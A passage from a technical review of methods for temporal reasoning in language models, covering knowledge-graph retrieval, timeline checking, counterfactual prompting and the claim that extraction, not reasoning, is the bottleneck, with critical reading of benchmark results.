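The walk can't reach Chen, but it reaches Ana about one time in three, although she had left two years earlier. Its formula, like the recency formulas for ranking documents, ignores when a fact stopped being true. The result also depends on the unit of time. If λ is 0.1 per day, a fact loses half its weight every week, and Ben gets almost all the probability.

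Next, TEPCA builds paths that lead backwards from the question's date, so that each fact is older than the one before it. It scores a path by how well its facts fit the question and one another, giving recent facts more weight. It also scores facts individually, roughly like this:

score = match with the question + log(recency) − log(how common the fact's entities and relation are)

The last term lowers the rank of facts about very active countries or very frequent relations, which would otherwise appear in the evidence for almost every question. A graph encoder turns the best paths into numbers that the language model can take as input, and the best individual facts go in as text.

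Finally, Wang fine-tunes the model, Llama-2-7B, in a way that depends on the date. A common method called LoRA leaves the model's original weights W alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them. TEPCA adds a gate g:

output = xW + (xA ⊙ g)B

g = tanh(xC) where xC is at least 0, and 0 elsewhere

The input x contains both a token and a timestamp, C is a third trained matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers item by item. Where an entry of g is zero, the corresponding part of the adjustment is off. The model can therefore use different adjustments for different dates.

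The next table gives results for ICEWS14, which covers the events of 2014. LGevo is an earlier system that doesn't use a language model.

| Version | First guess right | Right answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCA | 37.1% | 76.8% |
| without the random walks | 35.9% | 75.9% |
| with ordinary LoRA | 34.7% | 74.8% |
| without path selection | 33.9% | 72.7% |
| without selection of individual facts | 31.8% | 75.1% |
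| LGevo | 36.7% | 72.8% |

TEPCA's lead over LGevo on the first guess is 0.4 points, or about 30 questions in a test set of 7,371, and could easily be due to chance. Its four-point lead on the top ten guesses is more convincing. On GDELT, a second and noisier set of events, TEPCA's first guess was right 14.3 per cent of the time, compared with 13.9 per cent for the best earlier system.

Each component helps, but none of these tests removes only the time rules. Removing path selection, for example, also removes the check on whether a path is relevant. The evidence that the gate helps with reasoning about time is even weaker. Wang also tried it on eight sets of common-sense and reading questions that don't involve dated graphs, and the average score of Llama-2-7B rose from 77.6 to 79.7 per cent. This gain is about as large as the gate's contribution on ICEWS14, so the gate may help because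 it makes fine-tuning more flexible in general.

TEPCA's first guess was wrong for 63 per cent of the questions, but this figure doesn't measure how often it reached an impossible conclusion. Suppose a graph ends in 2022 and a system predicts that Ben will direct the agency in 2023. The forecast is wrong, because Chen took over, but it doesn't conflict with anything recorded up to 2022. The claim that Chen signed the 2020 merger, however, does conflict with the record. Restricting a forecasting system to past facts mainly prevents it from seeing the answer in advance, which a fair test requires anyway.

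In the benchmark that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Explainable Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, models must predict whether an event will happen and explain why. To create questions with the answer "no", Jiang and colleagues take a recorded event and replace one of the parties. If the graph records that Barack Obama consulted China on a certain day, the new question might be whether he would consult Japan. The expected answer is "no" because the graph contains no such event, but nothing about the date makes it impossible.

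The scoring of the explanations doesn't test their chronology either. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations after being given the right answers, and the scores measure how closely another model's text resembles them. An explanation with two events in the wrong order could still score well. Jiang and colleagues found that models working from text alone often explained their predictions poorly, so their method, GETER, also gives the language model a numerical summary of the graph.

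In *Bridging Graph Structure and Knowledge-Guided Editing for Interpretable Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Fan, Yao and colleagues (2026) go further and let a language model edit the evidence. Their system, IGETR, finds paths with a graph network, and DeepSeek-V3 then keeps, removes or revises each step. Revised steps have to stay in time order and use entities and relations from the graph, but the resulting facts don't have to be in the graph, so a correctly ordered path can include an event that nobody recorded. Such an event may be a useful guess in a forecast, but it would be a confabulation in an answer about the past. In forecasting on ICEWS14, IGETR's first prediction was right 35.7 per cent of the time, up from 32.5 per cent for the graph network it builds on.

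Fan and colleagues replaced the real dates with plain numbers in the editing prompt, so that DeepSeek-V3 couldn't easily use memorized facts about what happened on a given day. More forecasting studies should take this precaution, because a model trained on text from the 2020s may have memorized some events of 2014, and asking it to predict them then partly tests memorization.

### Gaps and errors in the graph

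A filter can return wrong answers when the dates it compares are wrong or incomplete. The example of the two presidents in Tan and colleagues' 2026 paper gives Biden's presidency as "2021–", with no end date, although he left office in January 2025. A program that treated the missing end date as "still in office" would return Biden for 2026. Missing end dates caused the same problem in ChronoScope.

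Dates can also be too coarse. In FAITH's example, Ronaldo's time at Juventus runs from 1 January 2018 to 26 August 2021. He joined in July 2018, so the first date probably comes from a record that gave only the year. For a question about May 2018, a filter using this interval would keep Juventus, although he was still at Real Madrid.

One of the published demonstrations contains an anachronism. Qian and colleagues show their system answering the question of who held a position in the 4th US Congress and was also secretary of state under Andrew Jackson. The answer key lists Martin Van Buren, Edward Livingston and Louis McLane, and the system gives the same three names. Only Livingston was a member of that Congress, which sat from 1795 to 1797, when Van Buren was at most 14 and McLane was younger. The mistake probably lies in the graph or in the program that generated the question. Either way,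 a system that answers according to its data repeats the error and is marked fully correct.

If a fact is missing, the result depends on what else the graph contains. If the agency's graph has no record of Ben, a search for the director in 2020 returns nothing, which is at least a sign that something is wrong. But if Ana's end date is missing too, the search wrongly returns Ana. Zhang and colleagues describe the same weakness in TCC-RAG, which switches to a search by meaning when the lists return nothing but can't detect a wrong result. The lists returned something for 84 per cent of the MultiTQ questions, and 91 per cent of those answers were right. Accuracy on the remaining questions was 49 per cent.

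MultiTQ and TimeQuestions come with a finished graph, but an organisation that wants to use this method on its own documents would first have to build one, usually with a language model. That step can introduce the errors the graph is supposed to prevent. For example, if a 2026 article mentions "Ben, the agency's director at the time of the merger", the extraction program could record Ben as director in 2026 by using the article's date instead of the merger's. The filter would then rely on the wrong date. None of these papers measures how often this happens.

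The questions are also unusually regular. Nearly all of those in MultiTQ express their time condition with a few words such as "before" and "first", so TCC-RAG can detect the conditions with fixed patterns. People also write phrases like "under the previous director" or "once the dust had settled after the merger", which a list of patterns would miss. Even when the wording is regular, the data may not determine a single answer. The finest time unit in ICEWS14 and MultiTQ is the day, and for one "first after" question Zhang and colleagues found several qualifying events on the same date, only one of which was in the answer key.

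Finally, a model can misread dated facts even when it receives the right ones. TCC-RAG tests this fairly cleanly, because Llama-3.1-8B prepared the search in every run and only the model that wrote the answer changed. DeepSeek-Chat got 84.7 per cent of answers right and Llama-3.1-8B got 76.2 per cent. On questions that combined conditions, the gap was 11 points. Some of the difference may come from answers in the wrong format, or from questions that DeepSeek could answer from memory, but Llama evidently failed to use some of the facts it was given.

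The order and number of facts also affect accuracy. When Qian and colleagues shuffled the retrieved facts instead of listing them by date, their system's score on combined conditions fell from 40.9 to 34.1 per cent. It also did slightly worse with 25 facts than with 20, although the longer list contained the right answer more often. These are small or older models, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a date filter controls only what goes into the model, so the model could still receive Ben's record, with both dates, and then write a step that puts Chen in office in 2020.

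## Writing out the timeline and checking each step

Before accepting a conclusion, a system can compare each step with a timeline and catch one that puts Chen in office in 2020. The model can make the comparison itself or pass the dates to a program.

### Running the agency chain through a check

A program can turn each step of the chain about the merger into a condition on dates and test it against the agency's records:

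| Step | Condition | With the dates filled in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen directs the agency in 2026 | Chen's start ≤ 2026 < Chen's end | 2023 ≤ 2026, no end yet | accepted |
| The agency merged in 2020 | merger date = 2020 | 2020 = 2020 | accepted |
| Chen signed the merger | Chen's start ≤ merger date < Chen's end | 2023 ≤ 2020 | rejected |

To reject the third step, the program needs a rule that whoever signs a merger must be director on that day. Without the rule, the program doesn't connect signing to being director, so it accepts all three steps. Even with the rule, it accepts them if Chen's start date is missing, because it can then assume any date that fits.

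A model can make the same comparison in words without being told that directors sign mergers. But the model that made the mistake then has to find it, and it may guess a missing date.

### A timeline and a second look

Bazaga, Blloshmi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Over Time*, leave all the checking to the model. Their method, TISER, has four stages:

1. The model reasons through the question.
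2. It lists the relevant events in order, with their dates.
3. It compares its reasoning with this timeline and corrects any errors, repeating the process if necessary.
4. It gives the answer.

In the merger example, the first stage might produce "Chen". The timeline would then read "2018, Ben takes office; 2020, merger; 2023, Chen takes office", and in the third stage the model should detect that Chen took office after the merger.

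Bazaga and colleagues also trained two small models on about 60,000 worked examples of this procedure. GPT-4o wrote one version of the examples from prompts that included the right answer, and the researchers kept only the examples that ended with that answer. This filter doesn't check the steps, so examples that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning stay in the training data.

The next table gives the average percentage of exactly right answers on five test sets, calculated from the published score for each set.

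| Model | Ordinary prompt | TISER prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the examples | 56.3 | 91.1 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the examples | 60.1 | 88.7 |

The prompt alone added three or four points, and it lowered Mistral's score on three of the five sets. The large gains came from training a small model to write out the stages and then letting it do so. Training Qwen on the same questions with ordinary answers raised its score only to 55.4.

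The training and test questions came from the same collections, so the trained models may have learned habits that suit those collections. But much of the gain carried over to *Test of Time*, the benchmark with invented entities. Training raised Qwen's score there from 22.5 to 68.5 per cent with the TISER prompt and from 18.0 to 45.7 per cent with an ordinary one.

Bazaga and colleagues tested what each stage adds by removing one at a time from the prompt for the trained Qwen. The average fell from 91.1 to 83.1 per cent without the initial reasoning, 82.3 without the timeline and 80.0 without the reflection. (The paper prints averages of 70.5 to 73.5 for these three versions, which don't match its own scores for the five sets and would roughly double the effect.) Even the smaller drops may overstate what each stage adds, because the model was trained with all four.

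Reflection can approve a guess, as one of the paper's rejected examples shows. The question was which team the footballer Conor Sammon played for in February 2014. The records listed him at Derby County from 2012 to 2014 and at Ipswich Town from 2014 to 2015, without giving months. GPT-4o's timeline included a guess that the move was "likely after February". Its reflection then checked the reasoning against this timeline, and the two inevitably agreed because both relied on the guess. GPT-4o answered Derby, although the prompt had given Ipswich as the right answer. Derby was probably correct, since Sammon went to Ipswich on loan for the 2014–15 season, but neither the records nor the reflection established that.

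In the paper's main illustration, a marriage lasts from 1968 until 1980, when the husband dies, and the question is whether the couple were still married when he died. Qwen first concludes that they weren't, then on reflection changes its answer to the expected "true". Both answers rely on the same dates and differ only in whether an interval includes its last moment. If intervals exclude their end date, as they do in the formula for the agency's directors, the first answer was right.

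### Facts in a fixed form

Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NeSTR*, argue that reflection works better when the facts have a clear structure. Their method first has the model rewrite each fact in a fixed form, such as:

director(agency, Ben, 2018, 2023)

The model then selects the facts that bear on the question and draws a conclusion, checks that at least one fact supports it, revises its work if none does, and answers. A fact bears on the question if the two periods overlap:

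fact's start ≤ question's end, and question's start ≤ fact's end

The merger question's period starts and ends in 2020, so the rule keeps only Ben's record, as a date filter on a graph would. But the rule counts both ends of an interval, so it would keep both Ana's and Ben's records for a question about 2018, and both of Sammon's clubs for 2014.

The same model writes the facts, applies the rule and checks for consistency in one piece of text. No program runs, although the notation looks like code. The model can therefore write that a conclusion passed the check without having compared the dates correctly.

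Liang and colleagues tested NeSTR without any training. The table gives average percentages of exactly right answers on four test sets that Bazaga and colleagues had also used.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | TISER | NeSTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.1 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.9 | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.7 | 80.2 | 85.2 |

NeSTR scores zero to five points higher than TISER. Its gains over the ordinary prompt are much larger but hard to trust. Qwen2.5-7B averages 7.1 per cent with that prompt in the NeSTR evaluation, while Bazaga and colleagues' figures for the same model and test sets average 53.8 per cent. The difference probably comes from the wording of the prompt or the format of the answers, so part of NeSTR's apparent gain in reasoning may come from better formatting.

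Removing the consistency check lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 85.2 to 79.3 per cent, and removing the reflection lowered it to 79.9. A version that used only the structured facts and fixed rules scored 81.0 overall, but it beat the full method by 88.2 to 81.7 per cent on the harder half of TimeQA, one of the benchmarks. If the 88.2 is right, the extra stages changed some correct answers to wrong ones. It may be a copying error, though, because this version scored almost the same on the easier half (88.3), while every other version scored at least 12 points lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones.

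### Asking the opposite question

A model can also test an answer by asking itself a question whose answer has to fit with it. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, do this in three steps. Suppose the question is "Did Chen become director before the merger?" The model first writes a version with a different meaning, such as "Did Chen become director after the merger?" It answers that version, then answers the original with both questions in view. If "yes" seemed right both times, it has to reconsider, because:

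X before Y is true ⇒ X after Y is false

The reverse doesn't hold. Two events can overlap, so "no" may be the right answer to both questions.

Kim and Hwang compared the counterfactual method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with self-review, in which the model reviews its own answer. They tested all three on TempEvalQA-Bi, which has questions about the order of events stated in an article, and TRACIE, which has questions about events that a short story only implies. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers for step-by-step reasoning, self-review and the counterfactual method.

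| Model | TempEvalQA-Bi | TRACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.6 / 63.6 / 75.9 | 63.0 / 62.5 / 68.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.4 / 77.0 / 87.3 | 80.1 / 80.0 / 86.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.3 / 86.8 / 88.8 | 73.2 / 74.4 / 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 / 93.1 / 93.8 | 80.2 / 82.7 / 85.8 |

The counterfactual method did best every time, although it barely beat self-review for GPT-4o on the first test. Self-review helped the two GPT models but not the two Llama models. Asking a model to look for mistakes in general seems less reliable than asking it a specific question that can expose one.

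A contradiction between the two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. When Kim and Hwang used the reverse of Llama-3-8B's answer to the counterfactual question as the final answer, the results were much worse than when the model used both answers to produce the final one. Asking one counterfactual question worked better than asking three, five or seven.

Kim and Hwang report large falls in "inconsistency", such as from 32.4 to 17.6 per cent for GPT-4o on TRACIE. But they count a group of related questions as inconsistent if any answer in it is wrong. If a model wrongly puts Chen before the merger in both answers, the answers are consistent with each other but still count as inconsistent. The measure is therefore closer to a strict accuracy score, and the falls don't show how often models stopped contradicting themselves.

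The method helped little or not at all on questions with explicit dates. On TimeQA, GPT-4o mini got 41.0 per cent right with the method and 43.3 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. When the dates are available, as they are for the merger, comparing them directly makes more sense.

### A consistent timeline can be false

A program that compares dates won't talk itself into accepting 2023 ≤ 2020, but it depends entirely on the dates it receives. Suppose a model reads a careless article and extracts this timeline:

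> Ana, 2012 to 2018; Ben, 2018 to 2019; Chen, from 2019; merger, 2020

The program now accepts "Chen signed the merger" because 2019 ≤ 2020. The timeline contains no contradiction, so logical checking won't find the error. Someone has to compare the timeline with a reliable source.

If the timeline also included the correct record that Ben was director until 2023, a rule that the agency has only one director at a time would expose the conflict with Chen's dates. The program still couldn't tell whose dates were wrong.

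*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* used 360 stories to measure how much a program can correct models' answers by making their timelines consistent. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, looked for a consistent timeline that changed as few of each model's answers as possible. On the relations the models had supplied, accuracy improved by at most 2.5 percentage points, and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it changed by less than 0.1 points. Only 22 to 55 per cent of the answers the solver altered went from wrong to right.

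DeepSeek's timelines contained few contradictions for the solver to use. When the model stated the same relation in both directions, as in "A before B" and "B after A", the two statements disagreed in only 0.3 per cent of cases, even though about a quarter of its relations were wrong.

The solver raised the models' overall scores by 5.8 to 13.9 points, mostly by filling in relations they had left out. Little of this gain came from logic, since filling every gap with "before", the most common relation, worked better. DeepSeek scored 70 per cent with that simple rule and 59 per cent with the solver.

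### Is reasoning the bottleneck?

If a program can do the logic perfectly and still be wrong because of its input, perhaps the main difficulty lies in producing the input. Tran (2026), in *Temporal Reasoning Is Not the Bottleneck*, argues for this in roughly three steps:

1. When a system has the correct dated events, it answers every question correctly.
2. When it has to get the events from text, it makes more errors the less explicit the text is, although the logic stays the same.
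3. The errors therefore come from turning text into events, and reasoning about time isn't the bottleneck.

In Tran's system, Llama-3-70B turns the text into a graph of events, and a symbolic engine, a program that follows fixed logical rules, derives the answer from the graph. A separate signal flags doubtful steps so that the system can search for more evidence or change the graph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first two tests supply the structure, TimeX-NLI contains noisy and only partly explicit relations, and TRACIE consists of stories.

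| System | Synthetic questions | Date arithmetic | TimeX-NLI | TRACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B alone | 56.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 | 50.1 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 100 | 100 | 63.2 | 50.0 |
| Both, without the signal | 100 | 100 | 68.4 | 50.3 |
| Full system | 100 | 100 | 75.1 | 50.2 |

The paper's main result is that its symbolic engine, working without a language model, answered all 4,000 questions correctly when given the structure. This is expected of a program that does date arithmetic. Llama-3-70B, working alone, got about half of the same structured questions wrong. These figures support the first premise for the engine, but they count against the conclusion if it is about language models. A model that fails when given the structure does have a problem with reasoning, or at least with reasoning in the short answers this test seems to have required.

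The second premise relies heavily on TRACIE, where the full system made 249 errors and had an accuracy of 50.2 per cent, so there must have been about 500 questions. All the errors were false negatives, where the system answered "no" instead of "yes". If the correct answers were evenly split, it answered "yes" only about once. Tran attributes the errors to the system failing to extract the implied events from the stories, which seems right.

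That doesn't mean the stories were too hard for the model to understand. Kim and Hwang got 79.9 per cent on TRACIE from Llama-3-70B by giving it three examples and asking for a direct answer, and 86.5 per cent with their counterfactual method. Tran gave the model no examples, which may explain some of the difference, but the model can evidently understand a lot in these stories that didn't make it into Tran's graph. The result points to a bottleneck in Tran's system that a system letting the model work from the text may not have.

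The signal that flags doubtful steps has a similar limit to the solver. It gives each step a lower bound L and an upper bound U on how well the evidence supports it, both between 0 and 1, and calculates a penalty:

penalty = β × the model's uncertainty + (1 − β) × max(0, ε − (U − L))

Here β sets the balance between the two parts, and ε is a small threshold. The second part is meant to detect contradictions, but it penalises any narrow range. A step that the evidence fully supports (L = U = 1) gets the same penalty as one it rules out (L = U = 0). The published formula therefore can't distinguish the two, although removing the signal lowered accuracy on TimeX-NLI from 75.1 to 68.4 per cent. On TRACIE, the signal stayed low while half the answers were wrong, because a graph with missing events contains nothing for those answers to contradict.

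The puzzles built by Zhou and colleagues test the model's own reasoning more directly, because they state the relations between events explicitly and don't let the model use an outside program. GPT-5-mini gave a right answer with valid steps for 93.5 per cent of the easiest puzzles but only 72.5 per cent of the hardest, compared with 75.5 per cent of the hardest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wrong conclusions drawn from the stated relations accounted for 89 per cent of GPT-5-mini's logical errors and 96 per cent of Claude's. Tran's explanation can't cover these cases, because there was no text left to misread. However, Claude's final answers were almost perfect even on the hardest puzzles, and the program that judged the steps was strict.

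TISER's results are also evidence against a general version of Tran's claim. In its published examples, the model receives facts that already have dates, such as Sammon's clubs with their years, and Liang and colleagues define NeSTR's task in the same way. Most of the work of turning text into dated events is therefore already done. The trained Qwen2.5-7B still scored 35 points higher when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, so using the dates correctly is clearly a separate difficulty for a small model.

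The claim is more plausible for the strongest current models. GPT-5.2 combines stated relations almost without error, but newer models still misread the order of events in stories. The study of 360 stories adds some support. When a model got a relation right, 66 to 78 per cent of the time it had also got right two others that together implied it. It rarely had such a pair for relations it got wrong or left out. The errors therefore clustered, as they would if the model had misplaced an event, although the discarded rows would also produce clusters.

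### Does the model use its own timeline?

A model that writes a correct timeline and then answers correctly may not have used the timeline to reach its answer. It could have relied on the original text or its memory, or guessed.

Panas, Payani and Belle (2025), in *Unreasonable effectiveness of LLM reasoning*, tested this by modifying an existing method in which a model turns a text into a timeline and then answers questions from it. They kept the first step but gave the second to a rule-based program that uses Allen's relations. They expected the program to do better because it doesn't make mistakes in logic, but it didn't. Both versions seemed close to the highest score that the extracted timelines allowed.

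This result fits Tran's view that extraction sets the limit. But when the researchers looked more closely, they found that the model did make reasoning mistakes. It offset some of them by answering other questions correctly through shortcuts instead of reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the model reasons as well as the program.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two can end up with the same score. Let e be the share of questions for which the extracted timeline is good enough to give the right answer. A perfect program that relies on the timeline scores about e. Let m be the share of those questions that the model gets wrong anyway, and g the share of the remaining questions that it gets right despite a bad timeline. The model's score is:

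e × (1 − m) + (1 − e) × g

The scores are equal when e × m = (1 − e) × g. For example, suppose that 90 per cent of the timelines are good and the model makes a mistake on 5 per cent of those. It loses 4.5 points, and it gets them back if it guesses right on 45 per cent of the questions with bad timelines. For yes-or-no questions, that is slightly worse than tossing a coin. (These numbers are invented. Panas and colleagues describe the actual effect on performance as small.)

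The balance matters because a user can trace a wrong answer from the program to a wrong date in the timeline, but can't trace a guess by the model. If the model answers "Ben" when its timeline puts Chen in office in 2020, the answer is right but the timeline given to explain it is wrong, and the next answer based on that timeline may be wrong.

A direct way to test whether a model uses its timeline would be to swap Ben's and Chen's dates after the model has written them. A model that relies on the timeline should then answer "Chen", so one that still answers "Ben" is getting the name from somewhere else.
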